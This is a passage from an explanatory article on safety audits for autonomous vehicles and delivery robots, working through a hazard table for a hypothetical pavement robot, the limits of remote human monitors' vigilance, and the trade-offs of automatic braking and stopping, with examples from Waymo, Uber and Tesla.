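If the answer to the last step is a death or serious injury, the hazard needs another safety layer. The company should repeat the audit whenever it changes the speed, route, software or staffing.

A hypothetical robot weighs 50 kilograms and delivers groceries along pavements at 2 metres a second. An employee in an office watches video from four of these robots and can stop any of them.

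| Hazard | What detects it | Time available | Measured detection rate | Outcome without the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out of a doorway | A laser scanner that stops the robot | 1 second | 4,990 of 5,000 track trials | The robot usually stops, but bumps into one person in 500 |
| An open cellar hatch | The employee | 3 seconds | None | The robot falls on anyone working below |
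| A car at a side street | The employee | 4 seconds | None | The car hits the robot or swerves towards people |
| The robot has stopped on a narrow pavement | A passer-by who phones the company | Several minutes | None | A wheelchair user has to go into the road |

The hatch and the side street are vigilance dependencies. The employee looks at each screen for two seconds in every eight, so each robot goes unwatched for six seconds at a time. Suppose that video delay, the employee's reaction and braking take up two of the three seconds before the robot reaches the hatch. The employee then has to look at the right screen within one second. They will miss 0.75 × (1 − 1/6), or about 62 percent, of hatches by the earlier formula for glances, even if they never get tired.

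A sensor that detects a drop in front of the wheels and cuts the motor would keep the robot out of the hatch. At side streets, the robot could wait at the kerb and request permission to cross. If a half-hour delivery includes eight crossings and each takes 20 seconds to check, one employee could in theory serve 11 robots instead of watching four. But somebody who approves crossings all day may start to approve them without looking, so the company should use routes with pedestrian signals where it can. To avoid blocking the pavement, a robot that has stopped for more than 30 seconds could alert staff and pull in against a wall.

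If Uber had taken the last step in 2018, it would have had to record a fatal collision as the outcome when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

### What these designs cost

Automatic protection causes false alarms. Suppose a separate brake prevents a serious collision once every million miles but also stops the car needlessly once every 10,000. Over 10 million miles, it will prevent ten serious collisions and make 1,000 needless stops. If one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, the brake will cause ten rear-end collisions while preventing ten serious ones. That is worthwhile at 25 mph, when most rear-end collisions only damage the cars, but may not be on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

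Stopping can also be dangerous. The Honda that a Ford hit in San Antonio had stopped in the middle lane of a highway at night, and a robotaxi with a simple backup system might stop there too. A stopped car can block an ambulance or sit on a railway crossing. CBS News lists robotaxis shutting down during a San Francisco power outage among Waymo's problems. So engineers have to decide where a car may stop, and sometimes a damaged car will be safer if it continues slowly to a better place.

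Safety layers can also fail together, just as two operators can miss the same hazard. Low sun, for example, could blind the cameras of both the main system and the separate brake. Cars that run the same software can fail together too. The three Waymos near Burlingame entered the same closure, and a software fault that affects one car may affect thousands, whereas human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at roadworks on the same day.

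Removing the human monitor also removes someone who might notice a failure no designer foresaw. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He told CBS News that he saw the signs and lights while the car sped up, and thought he and his fiancée were going to die. An attentive safety driver could have braked on seeing the same signs and lights.

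But monitors cause some accidents too, such as the two in which Tesla's remote operators drove into a fence and a barricade. Waymo claims 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than an average human driver over 220 million autonomous miles, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. The comparison is Waymo's own, and average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, but it still makes it hard to argue that every robotaxi needs a person behind the wheel. Robotaxis that are safer on average could still be seriously dangerous in one situation, such as a closed lane with people working in it.

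Waymo says it will continue its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who will have much the same task as Google's commuters in 2012, on the same kind of road. The specialists may well catch failures that the software misses, but road workers should not have to depend on them doing so. Waymo could, for instance, get the times and places of planned closures from the road authorities and keep its test cars off those stretches, whether or not the specialist is paying attention.
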